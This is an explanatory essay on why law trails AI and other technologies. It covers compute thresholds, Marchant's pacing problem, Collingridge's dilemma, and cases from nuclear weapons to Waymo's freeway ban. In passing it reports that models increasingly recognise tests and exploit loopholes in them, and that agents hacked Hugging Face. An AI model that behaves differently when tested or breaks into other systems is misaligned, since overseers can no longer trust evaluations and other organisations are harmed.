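A law written in general terms can stay valid however much AI improves. The EU's ban on social scoring applies regardless of how capable the system is. SB 53 requires a company to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets it revise the framework as its models improve. Older laws already apply to AI, so a person who uses a chatbot to commit fraud is still committing fraud. Companies can also write their own rules before any legislature acts. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and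 colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary, so a company could weaken its rules without breaking the law.

### The training-compute threshold

Some rules do go out of date quickly, and the best example is the *training-compute threshold*. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26. Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do.

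The EU's compute threshold stays the same as models grow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. Negotiators settled the EU's terms in December 2023. At that rate, the compute of the largest training runs would have grown tenfold by the time the duties for general-purpose models applied 20 months later, and 64-fold by December 2026. A threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models therefore covers more and more ordinary ones.

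A training-compute threshold can also miss models that it should cover. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer (inference compute). *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none of them imposes any duty based on inference compute. A capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24, well below the EU's threshold, in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones, and regulators mostly have to trust the companies' own figures for compute.

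Larger training runs still produce better models, as Bengio and colleagues also note, so a very large run is still a good reason to examine a model closely. But the compute threshold should not be permanent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers plan from the start to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metric itself. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks has remained much more useful than the threshold that triggers it. The Act does allow some adjustment, since the Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of what the model can do.

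### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of law should be compared with how fast people adopt AI, rather than how fast its capabilities improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate three stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology into actual use, as people and organisations decide to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and most of the effects on society come with diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. Their term "normal" still allows for effects that large, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

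Electricity is their main precedent for slow diffusion. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit from it because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work, not just swap steam engines for electric motors. Institutions slow diffusion too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can't use a new diagnostic system on patients until doctors have tested it and, in many cases, a regulator has approved it. On this view, slow institutions help keep the technology under control.

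The argument changes the ratio a good deal. If harm depends mainly on use, *d* should be the doubling time of use. If, for illustration, risky uses of AI doubled once a year and a law took 39 months, growth over that time would be about tenfold instead of 1,800-fold, and lawmakers could watch the first users for problems before most people were affected.

AI adoption has been fast by historical standards, but uneven. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses it, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. This speed is evidence against the idea that technology always spreads slowly enough to give governments plenty of time.

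Narayanan and Kapoor partly answered this in their essay. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Counting users therefore exaggerates how much AI has changed work. The number of users must also soon stop doubling, because 700 million can double only about three and a half times before it includes everybody on Earth. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google also support Narayanan and Kapoor's case. If models are that much weaker on real tasks than on tests, even at the companies that know them best, other organisations have good reason to adopt them slowly.

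Evidence from inside the AI companies is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. A company that builds a model can use it immediately, without having to persuade customers or, usually, satisfy a regulator. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that this kind of use is already speeding up AI research. If so, diffusion through a single industry speeds up invention, and the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories doesn't restrain it. Some dangers also need hardly any diffusion. The agents that hacked Hugging Face belonged to one company, and it would not have mattered how many other people were using AI. The EU's postponement is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it delayed duties on high-risk uses, which is where they expect institutions to slow adoption.

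They have since said more about when their view would stop applying, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They wrote it with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger and more general kind of system, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it in the near future. They still disagree, largely about whether that is likely to happen soon.

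METR's judgment tasks are relevant to this disagreement because an AI that can't tell which research is worth doing still needs people to direct it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work, and thought much more research was needed. Opus 5.5 designed tests better than earlier models did, which suggests that the weakness may not last, but METR has too few results to say how quickly it is disappearing.

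## Why law tends to trail technology

Law trails technology partly because legislatures, agencies and courts work slowly, and partly because nobody can write a good rule about a harm nobody has seen yet. Faster institutions would reduce only the first problem. Critics add that much of the lag is harmless and that governments sometimes choose to wait.

### Marchant's pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the pacing problem in detail in 2011. He argued that lawmakers tend to write rules as though technology and science won't change, and that the institutions that must update those rules are getting slower.

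His main example of a rule written for a static world is American air-pollution law. By 1990 many states had repeatedly missed the national limit for ozone, so Congress imposed a scale of increasingly strict duties on them. It tied the scale to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the EPA changed the limit and how it was measured. The scale no longer made sense, and much litigation followed.

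Marchant writes that a legislature can deal with only a few of the issues before it in any session, and tends to pick them by headlines and political urgency. Often an issue gets priority only after a disaster. Once the legislature has acted, it may not return to the subject for decades, sometimes because members agree that a law is out of date but can't agree on a replacement.

Congress leaves much of the detail to agencies, which usually publish a draft rule, collect public comments and issue a final version. Agencies have had to add more and more analysis to each rule, both to satisfy Congress and to survive lawsuits, and legal scholars call the resulting slowdown *ossification*. Courts are slow partly because they follow old decisions to keep the law predictable. When an appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged monopoly in 2001, it was judging conduct from six years earlier, and it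 complained that the products and the market had probably changed since.

According to Marchant, the lag between law and technology leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under no real rules at all. One outdated rule was the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists at the time thought such substances were rare, but they soon found that at least half of all chemicals might cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the clause, which it did in 1996. As examples of missing rules, Marchant pointed to assisted reproduction and genetic testing, which had no comprehensive framework in the United States.

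The ozone limit and the Delaney Clause went out of date because scientists learned more about health and Congress was slow to respond, not because a technology improved too fast. Much of Marchant's remaining evidence consists of experts saying that the law is behind in their fields. He also conceded that researchers disagree about how serious ossification is.

### How long American agencies take

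In a 2009 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could time 16 rules. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Congressman Edolphus Towns (2009) gave the averages for individual agencies in a letter to the White House budget director. The Securities and Exchange Commission took about a year, the EPA five and a half years and the Food and Drug Administration seven. Towns noted that the White House must review the EPA's and the FDA's rules but not the Commission's. That may explain some of the difference, though each average covers only a few rules.

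Workplace safety rules are among the slowest to be made. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that the standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. Officials and outside experts blamed extra procedure, changing priorities and the demanding standard of proof that courts apply to the agency's rules. According to the law firm Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, Congress had set a deadline for 9 of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished those in half the time on average. Agencies seem able to go faster when they are required to, but Congress may have set deadlines for the rules that already had the most support, so the deadlines probably don't explain the whole difference.

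Other counts give shorter times. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, in which rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years from when they first appeared on an agency's agenda. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of only 13 months, although a few almost instant rules pull that figure down. Cato, a libertarian think tank, argues that long delays are a problem at certain agencies, not across the federal government. OSHA is again the extreme case. It issued only four rules in the period Cato studied, and they took an average of ten years from proposal to completion.

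These figures show that some American rulemaking is slow, but testing Marchant's claim that it is slowing down would require comparable figures from earlier decades. They do suggest that the response times of AI laws are optimistic, because an agency normally starts work on a rule only after the legislature has given it the power to make one. If a new AI statute left its details to an agency that took GAO's average of four years, METR's time horizon would double about 13 more times at its present rate before the details were final.

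### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described a different obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which seldom happens. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people don't know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

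Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 there were few cars, and their makers could have changed the design fairly easily. But nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on oil. An official who wanted to limit exhaust fumes that year would not have known what limit to set or how to check it. Now scientists can measure the pollution precisely, but replacing the petrol car would also mean replacing much of the fuel supply and the industry that builds and repairs it. Collingridge used the term *entrenchment* for the way technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

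Waiting does not guarantee good evidence either. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge noted that a few experts can come to dominate a field, which makes their biases harder to discover. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of the leading scientific authority on lead resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

The dilemma is different from the pacing problem, though the two are often treated as the same. A legislature that could pass a law in an afternoon would solve the pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to put in a law about cars.

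Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a new technology's effects well enough to control it in advance. He therefore recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called *corrigible*. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake and undo its damage quickly and cheaply, and if that damage is small. This means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He accepted that flexibility usually costs more, since it often means giving up economies of scale.

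By this standard, some AI systems are much easier to correct than others. A company that finds a serious fault in a model running on its own servers can withdraw it the same day, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) can't recall the copies. Even a model on a company's servers becomes harder to withdraw as customers build their businesses around it. The data centres behind frontier models are also the sort of large, specialised investment that worried Collingridge.

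Croy objects that nobody can know early on how much corrigibility to build in. If it was impossible to foresee air pollution in 1908, it was also impossible to estimate the cost of monitoring it. Mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial, and when time is short, as in the race to the Moon, a less flexible approach may be reasonable. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system, without predicting what will happen to it. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether.

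Croy prefers a compromise in which developers always include some easily corrected options among the ones they pursue. He also thinks that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, people could predict the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the petrol car in 1908. Where people can reliably predict serious dangers, he agrees that development should be slower and easier to correct. If his argument is applied to AI, the case for such development depends heavily on how credible the forecasts of severe harm are. Those forecasts need not be precise, just as someone can sensibly pay for a fire escape without knowing when the building will burn.

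### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues restate Collingridge's problem for AI as the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change, and this version adds that a bad rule can too, as the Delaney Clause did for 38 years.

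The evidence about AI may not become clear even if policymakers wait. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could therefore have a dangerous capability that its developer fails to find before release. In 2025 several companies' tests couldn't rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so the companies released the models with extra safeguards. They can relax those safeguards later if the danger proves exaggerated, but the release itself is harder to reverse, because nobody can take back help that a model has already given.

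The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the same term. The panel, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, writes that policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, "but by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". It adds that dozens of measures for governing AI are already in use but rarely include any test of whether they work, and that the institutions needed to assess AI independently are still "embryonic". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

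The panel's summary of the dilemma mentions only the danger of acting late, not the danger of entrenching a bad rule, which makes early action look easier than it is. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch, telling governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). This is good advice for measures that are easy to reverse and that produce evidence themselves, such as a duty to report serious incidents, but it is riskier for detailed technical rules. Marchant, who also worries about slow law, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* that he doesn't want regulators to write 20-year statutes for technology they don't yet understand, because the statutes would be obsolete in six months.

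AI also has features that have made other technologies hard to govern. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates how much people know about a risk from how easily they can control its source. Its most difficult cases include risks that depend heavily on how people and politicians respond to an innovation, and technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities. Both descriptions fit general-purpose AI well. A regulator can assess a drug's safety for a particular disease, but a chatbot has no single purpose to test it against.

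### Objections to the idea of a lag

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, holds that most new technology falls under existing law without difficulty. Someone who steals an electric scooter is a thief, and no legislature needs to pass a scooter-theft act. She argues that technological change causes legal problems of four kinds, each of which has examples in AI or related technology:

- *New conduct may need a new rule.* AI made it easy to produce fake intimate images of real people, and Congress responded with the Take It Down Act.
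- *It may be uncertain how an existing rule applies.* Copyright law long predates AI, and judges have had to work out whether a company may train a model on books without the authors' permission.
- *A rule may cover too much or too little.* The EU's training-compute threshold catches more and more ordinary models and can miss a smaller one that reasons at length.
- *A rule may lose its purpose.* A requirement that every car have mirrors for its driver would be pointless in a car that nobody drives.

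Her list is more useful than a general complaint that law is behind, because each kind of problem calls for a different response. A court can settle an uncertainty, for instance, while a rule that has lost its purpose may only need repeal. Marchant cites the same four problems, so the two disagree mainly about how general they are. The best objection to her view is that an old law can apply to a new problem and still handle it terribly. The law of negligence applied to American factory injuries throughout the half century of delay that Ogburn described, and it left many injured workers with nothing. Courts also usually act after the damage, which is little help if the damage is very large or permanent.

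Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, and the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut have a more basic objection. They regard "law lag" as a story in which science leads and law deals with the consequences. In this story, scientists discover what is possible and identify the risks, and the public gets a say only after the important choices have been made. Hurlbut traces the story's influence partly to the way scientists remember their 1975 meeting at Asilomar on recombinant DNA. The story also leaves out how much law does to create technology, through patents, public funding and rules about who pays for damage. One example is the American government's large orders for early computer chips during the Apollo programme.

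Law sometimes gets ahead of science. In the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, judges and juries had to decide whether the implants were safe before researchers had adequate data. Marchant himself cites Jasanoff's account of these cases as an exception to his argument.

The objection is persuasive about who sets the agenda. People who believe that law can only follow technology are more likely to let AI companies decide what to build and to ask legislators only to deal with the side effects. But the objection doesn't refute a specific claim of delay. OSHA's standards did take years to finish, and a safety rule can come too late even if law helped to create the technology it governs.

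Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, thinks regulatory delay can be good because it leaves room for useful experiments. Entrepreneurs try things that no regulator would have thought of, and their customers find out which ones are valuable. An early rule might have banned some of these experiments or protected established companies from new competitors. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer says he is finishing a book on "evasive entrepreneurialism", his term for innovators who get around existing rules instead of waiting for permission. On his account, innovators deliberately use some of the gap between law and technology.

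Marchant partly agrees. In 2011 he thought it was too soon to regulate nanotechnology because nobody knew how it would develop or quite how to define it, and he accepted that premature rules can lock in inferior technology. Collingridge's work suggests a limit to Thierer's argument. Experiments are valuable when people can quickly notice failures and fix them. They are much less attractive when the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part, or when a technology becomes so entrenched during the experiment that nobody can act on the results. Thierer's approach probably suits most AI products, but it does not suit an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

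### Slowness, restraint and lack of authority

"The law is behind" can describe situations that have little in common. One is *slowness*, in which an institution has decided to act but takes a long time to do it. For example, 45 months passed between the Commission's proposal for the EU's AI Act and the first bans. The remedies are mostly procedural, such as the deadlines Congress set for some of OSHA's standards.

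*Deliberate restraint* means that someone with the power to act chooses not to. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in just seven months in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Whether or not he was right, a faster legislature would only have led to an earlier veto. People who object to this kind of lag have to change the decision-maker's mind or elect someone else.

*Absence of authority* means that an institution may want to act but lacks the power to. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can't compel a developer to submit to its tests. Many governments have even less power. The UN panel reports that most countries depend on AI systems they can't build, inspect or audit. Passing laws faster would help them little if the developer is in another country and can ignore those laws.

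All of these contribute to the lack of an American federal law for frontier developers. Congress is often gridlocked, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Federal agencies can't impose duties on AI companies without authority from a statute, so streamlining their procedures would do little unless Congress first gave one of them that authority.

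## Past technologies: when rules came late and when they did not

Governments have regulated some dangerous technologies within a few years of the first serious warning and others only after decades. In the cases below, the speed depended more on whether an institution already had authority over the technology than on how visible the harm was.

The table shows the time from the first documented warning by people with relevant expertise to the day a broad rule took effect. This is longer than the response time, which starts only when somebody formally proposes a rule.

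| Technology | First use | First serious warning | First broad binding rule | Years between warning and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, US law | 1945 | June 1945 | January 1947 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear weapons, treaty against their spread | 1945 | June 1945 | March 1970 | 25 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | 1973 | June 1976 | 3 |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, US aerosol ban | about 1930 | 1974 | 1978 | 4 |
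| Ozone-destroying chemicals, Montreal Protocol | about 1930 | 1974 | January 1989 | 15 |
| Car design | 1890s | 1930s | January 1968 | over 30 |
| Social media, harm to young users | about 2004 | 2011 | August 2023 | 12 |

These dates involve considerable judgment. Counting only "broad" rules leaves out narrower ones, such as Wisconsin's 1961 law requiring seat belts in new cars. The choice of starting date matters even more. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965 and Congress passed a car safety law the following September, so treating the book as the first warning would make car safety one of the quickest cases.

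### Nuclear weapons

Scientists warned the US government about a nuclear arms race before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. In June 1945, a committee led by the physicist James Franck sent the secretary of war a report predicting that a race would start by "the morning after our first demonstration" unless countries agreed on international control. The Franck Report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee also proposed tracking every pound of uranium mined, because no country would stake its existence on trusting another to keep an agreement. International inspectors now do something similar when they check countries' records of nuclear material. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005), the government ignored the Franck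 Report.

American law on the atomic bomb came quickly. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes nearly a year of drafting, during which Congress rejected an army-backed bill because it gave the military too much control. According to the Nuclear Museum, President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the wartime bomb project in January 1947. The government already owned the bombs and the factories, so it was mostly deciding which of its own departments should run them. The Act did not limit when a president could use the weapons or how many the country could build, and by the mid-1960s the United States had about 30,000.

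International rules took much longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

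The treaty's defenders often cite a forecast by President Kennedy. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, with about 12,187 warheads between them (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

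Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast was of what would happen "unless we are successful", so the lower number doesn't show that he was wrong. It doesn't show that the treaty worked either, because bombs were expensive and many countries that could have built them had American protection. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But 191 states have joined, and inspections have made it harder to build a bomb in secret, so the treaty probably deserves some of the credit. The remaining danger is not shrinking, as SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, finds that states are relying more on nuclear weapons after decades of efforts to reduce their role.

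Luck may explain part of the record too. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, notes that people commonly credit deterrence for the absence of nuclear war since 1945, but it lists 13 "disturbing close calls" since 1962. In October 1962, for example, four Soviet submarines reached the Atlantic in the week the American blockade of Cuba began, and all four had permission to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow, according to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016). The Taipei Times (2014) quotes the Chatham House report's finding that individuals, "often in disobedience of protocol", had several times prevented a launch, so official safeguards don't explain why those launches didn't happen.

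Surviving 13 close calls without a nuclear explosion is weak evidence that the risk was low. If each had an independent probability *p* of ending in an explosion, the chance of getting through all of them was (1 − *p*)^13, which is 88% if *p* was 1% and 51% if *p* was 5%. The list is also incomplete. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, says its own timeline covers only events the United States has declassified.

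### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford produced the first in 1972, using DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Other biologists worried about putting such DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and a group of them raised the concern in an open letter in 1973. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did.

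About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to risk. Harmless experiments needed ordinary laboratory care, while dangerous ones needed sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, or both. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH needed no new law to enforce them, because it could withdraw grants from universities that broke them. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them.

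NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as experiments showed less danger than people had feared. By Collingridge's standard the guidelines were a good decision, because they were easy to correct. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from an escaped recombinant organism, but that could mean that the precautions worked or that they were barely needed. Asilomar's organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting a huge secret programme that used genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs, and guidelines attached to American grants could not stop it.

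Dobie remarks that people who present a threat rarely ask others to stop them. The biologists of 1974 were an exception, and they went further than today's AI leaders by stopping their own work first. But they had less to lose, since postponing an experiment meant a delay and perhaps a missed discovery, while an AI company that pauses may lose its market to a rival.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as safe, non-flammable refrigerants, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

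The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when their damage to the ozone layer was still largely a theoretical prediction. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or simple pumps, some of which were cheaper. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and as industrial solvents. International negotiations made little progress until May 1985, when British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s.

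Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before the measurements that firmly tied Antarctic ozone loss to CFCs were published, so governments acted on strong but incomplete evidence. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992, members had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996.

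A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Compliance is unusually easy to check because CFCs can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply once the Chinese government acted.

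### Car safety and social media

Car crashes killed about 50,000 Americans in 1966, and few harms were more visible. Manufacturers and many officials blamed the drivers, so they concentrated on driver education and better roads. Since the 1930s some doctors had been arguing that car design mattered too, because injuries usually come from hitting the inside of the car. Seat belts and padded dashboards were cheap remedies. Ford advertised both in 1956, but its sales were disappointing, and the industry concluded that safety didn't sell.

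Nader's book gave the doctors' argument a much larger audience. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year with no votes against it, and the first federal standards for new cars applied from January 1968. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by more than three-quarters. But they had also been falling for decades before the Act, as roads and medicine improved, so the law can't account for the whole decline.

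With social media, the harm itself is in dispute. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned about cyberbullying and what it called "Facebook depression". In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. But large studies have mostly found weak links between screen use and teenagers' wellbeing, and it is hard to tell whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. Social media companies hold the best data and mostly decide who can study it.

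American law also protected the platforms. Under a 1996 statute, websites are generally not liable for what their users post, and no federal agency has general authority over how a social network is designed. The EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to children since August 2023, and Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts since December 2025. These rules came far too late for a generation if the harm to teenagers is as large as critics believe, though 12 years was a reasonable time to wait for evidence if the harm is small.

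### Waymo's freeway ban

California has regulated one kind of AI much faster. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Waymo stressed in a statement that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything in the construction zone (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

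The DMV could act within a week because California's legislature had already put it in charge of self-driving cars in 2012. According to *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (Billington, 2018), the DMV issued its first permit for testing without a driver at the end of October 2018, and its rules for such tests had been in force since April. So the rules came before the tests, though the state took six years to write them.

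The current rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, put most of the burden of proof on the company. To get a permit for ordinary cars, a company must test them for at least 50,000 miles and submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that they are safe. Afterwards it must report collisions, stranded vehicles and mileage. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", it can immediately cut the size of the fleet, limit the hours or types of road on which the cars operate, or require a person in the car. The company can demand a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then. To have it lifted, the company must show that it has fixed the problem.

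The response looks slower when earlier events are included. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after Waymo cars entered construction zones on 18 May. Waymo recalled its software and later resumed freeway service, but the same kind of failure happened again. The complete ban came only after this second round of incidents, almost six months after the first restrictions.

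The ban could also put passengers who switch to ordinary taxis at greater risk, since Waymo calculates that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, though, and doesn't show how its cars compare with human drivers around freeway construction crews. The DMV can easily reverse the ban if it proves mistaken. The DMV has authority only within the state, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets as well.

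### What the prompt cases had in common

Five conditions could explain why some rules came quickly: there were few companies or laboratories to regulate, the harm was visible, an affordable substitute existed, outsiders could check compliance, and a regulator already had the power to act. The slow cases help test these explanations, because a condition found in both slow and quick cases can't explain the difference in speed.

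| Case | Few actors | Visible harm | Affordable substitute | Checkable compliance | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as owner |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, at first | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, through grants |
| Ozone | Yes | From 1985 | Yes | Yes | In the US, but not internationally |
| Waymo | Yes | Near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car safety before 1966 | Yes | Yes, but blamed on drivers | Yes | Yes | No |
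| Social media | Yes | Disputed | No | Poorly | Little in the US |

Having few actors doesn't explain which technologies got rules early, since a handful of companies dominated both the American car market and social media. Visible harm explains little more. Biologists accepted rules before anyone had been hurt, while the United States had no federal car safety standard even as tens of thousands of people died in cars every year. For harm to lead to rules, people also have to agree on what caused it. The pattern best fits whether a regulator already had the power to act, but six cases can't prove much, and countries may give regulators strong powers mainly where they already take a danger seriously.

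Frontier AI has few developers, and they are about as easy to find as the makers of CFCs were, which should make it easier to govern. But these companies are spread across rival countries, and one developer who publishes a model's weights can create thousands of new actors in a day.

Some of the harm from AI is visible. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was public and had an obvious culprit. But if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, inspectors will see nothing wrong. People could also argue for years about whether AI caused slower harms, such as lost jobs or worse judgment, as they have with social media.

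The comparison with ozone is weakest on substitutes. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas was inside, so manufacturers could replace the harmful gas and keep the product. Buyers of a frontier model pay for its capability, which is also the source of much of the danger. An optimist can reply that a weaker or more specialised model is good enough for most work, and that access controls can block some dangerous uses without making the model less useful for everything else.

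A regulator can check some things about AI fairly easily. Large data centres are hard to hide, and an auditor can find out whether a company has followed its own safety framework. It is much harder to establish whether a model is safe. Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities the way scientists measure CFCs in the air, and the amount of computation used to train it is only a rough guide to them.

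The most important gap in the United States is the legal authority to stop unsafe AI models. California can take a driverless car off the freeway, but its law on frontier models, SB 53, creates no licence that the state could suspend. Government power to block unsafe releases, one of the measures AI leaders have asked Congress for, would fill much of this gap. The EU is better placed because its AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But that power covers models offered in Europe and would not necessarily reach one that an American company uses only internally.

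Frontier AI is like the technologies that were regulated promptly in that few companies are involved, but like social media in that it is hard to check compliance and agree on harm. Lawmakers can do little about the lack of a harmless substitute for AI, but they can give regulators standing authority before a crisis, as California did for driverless cars.

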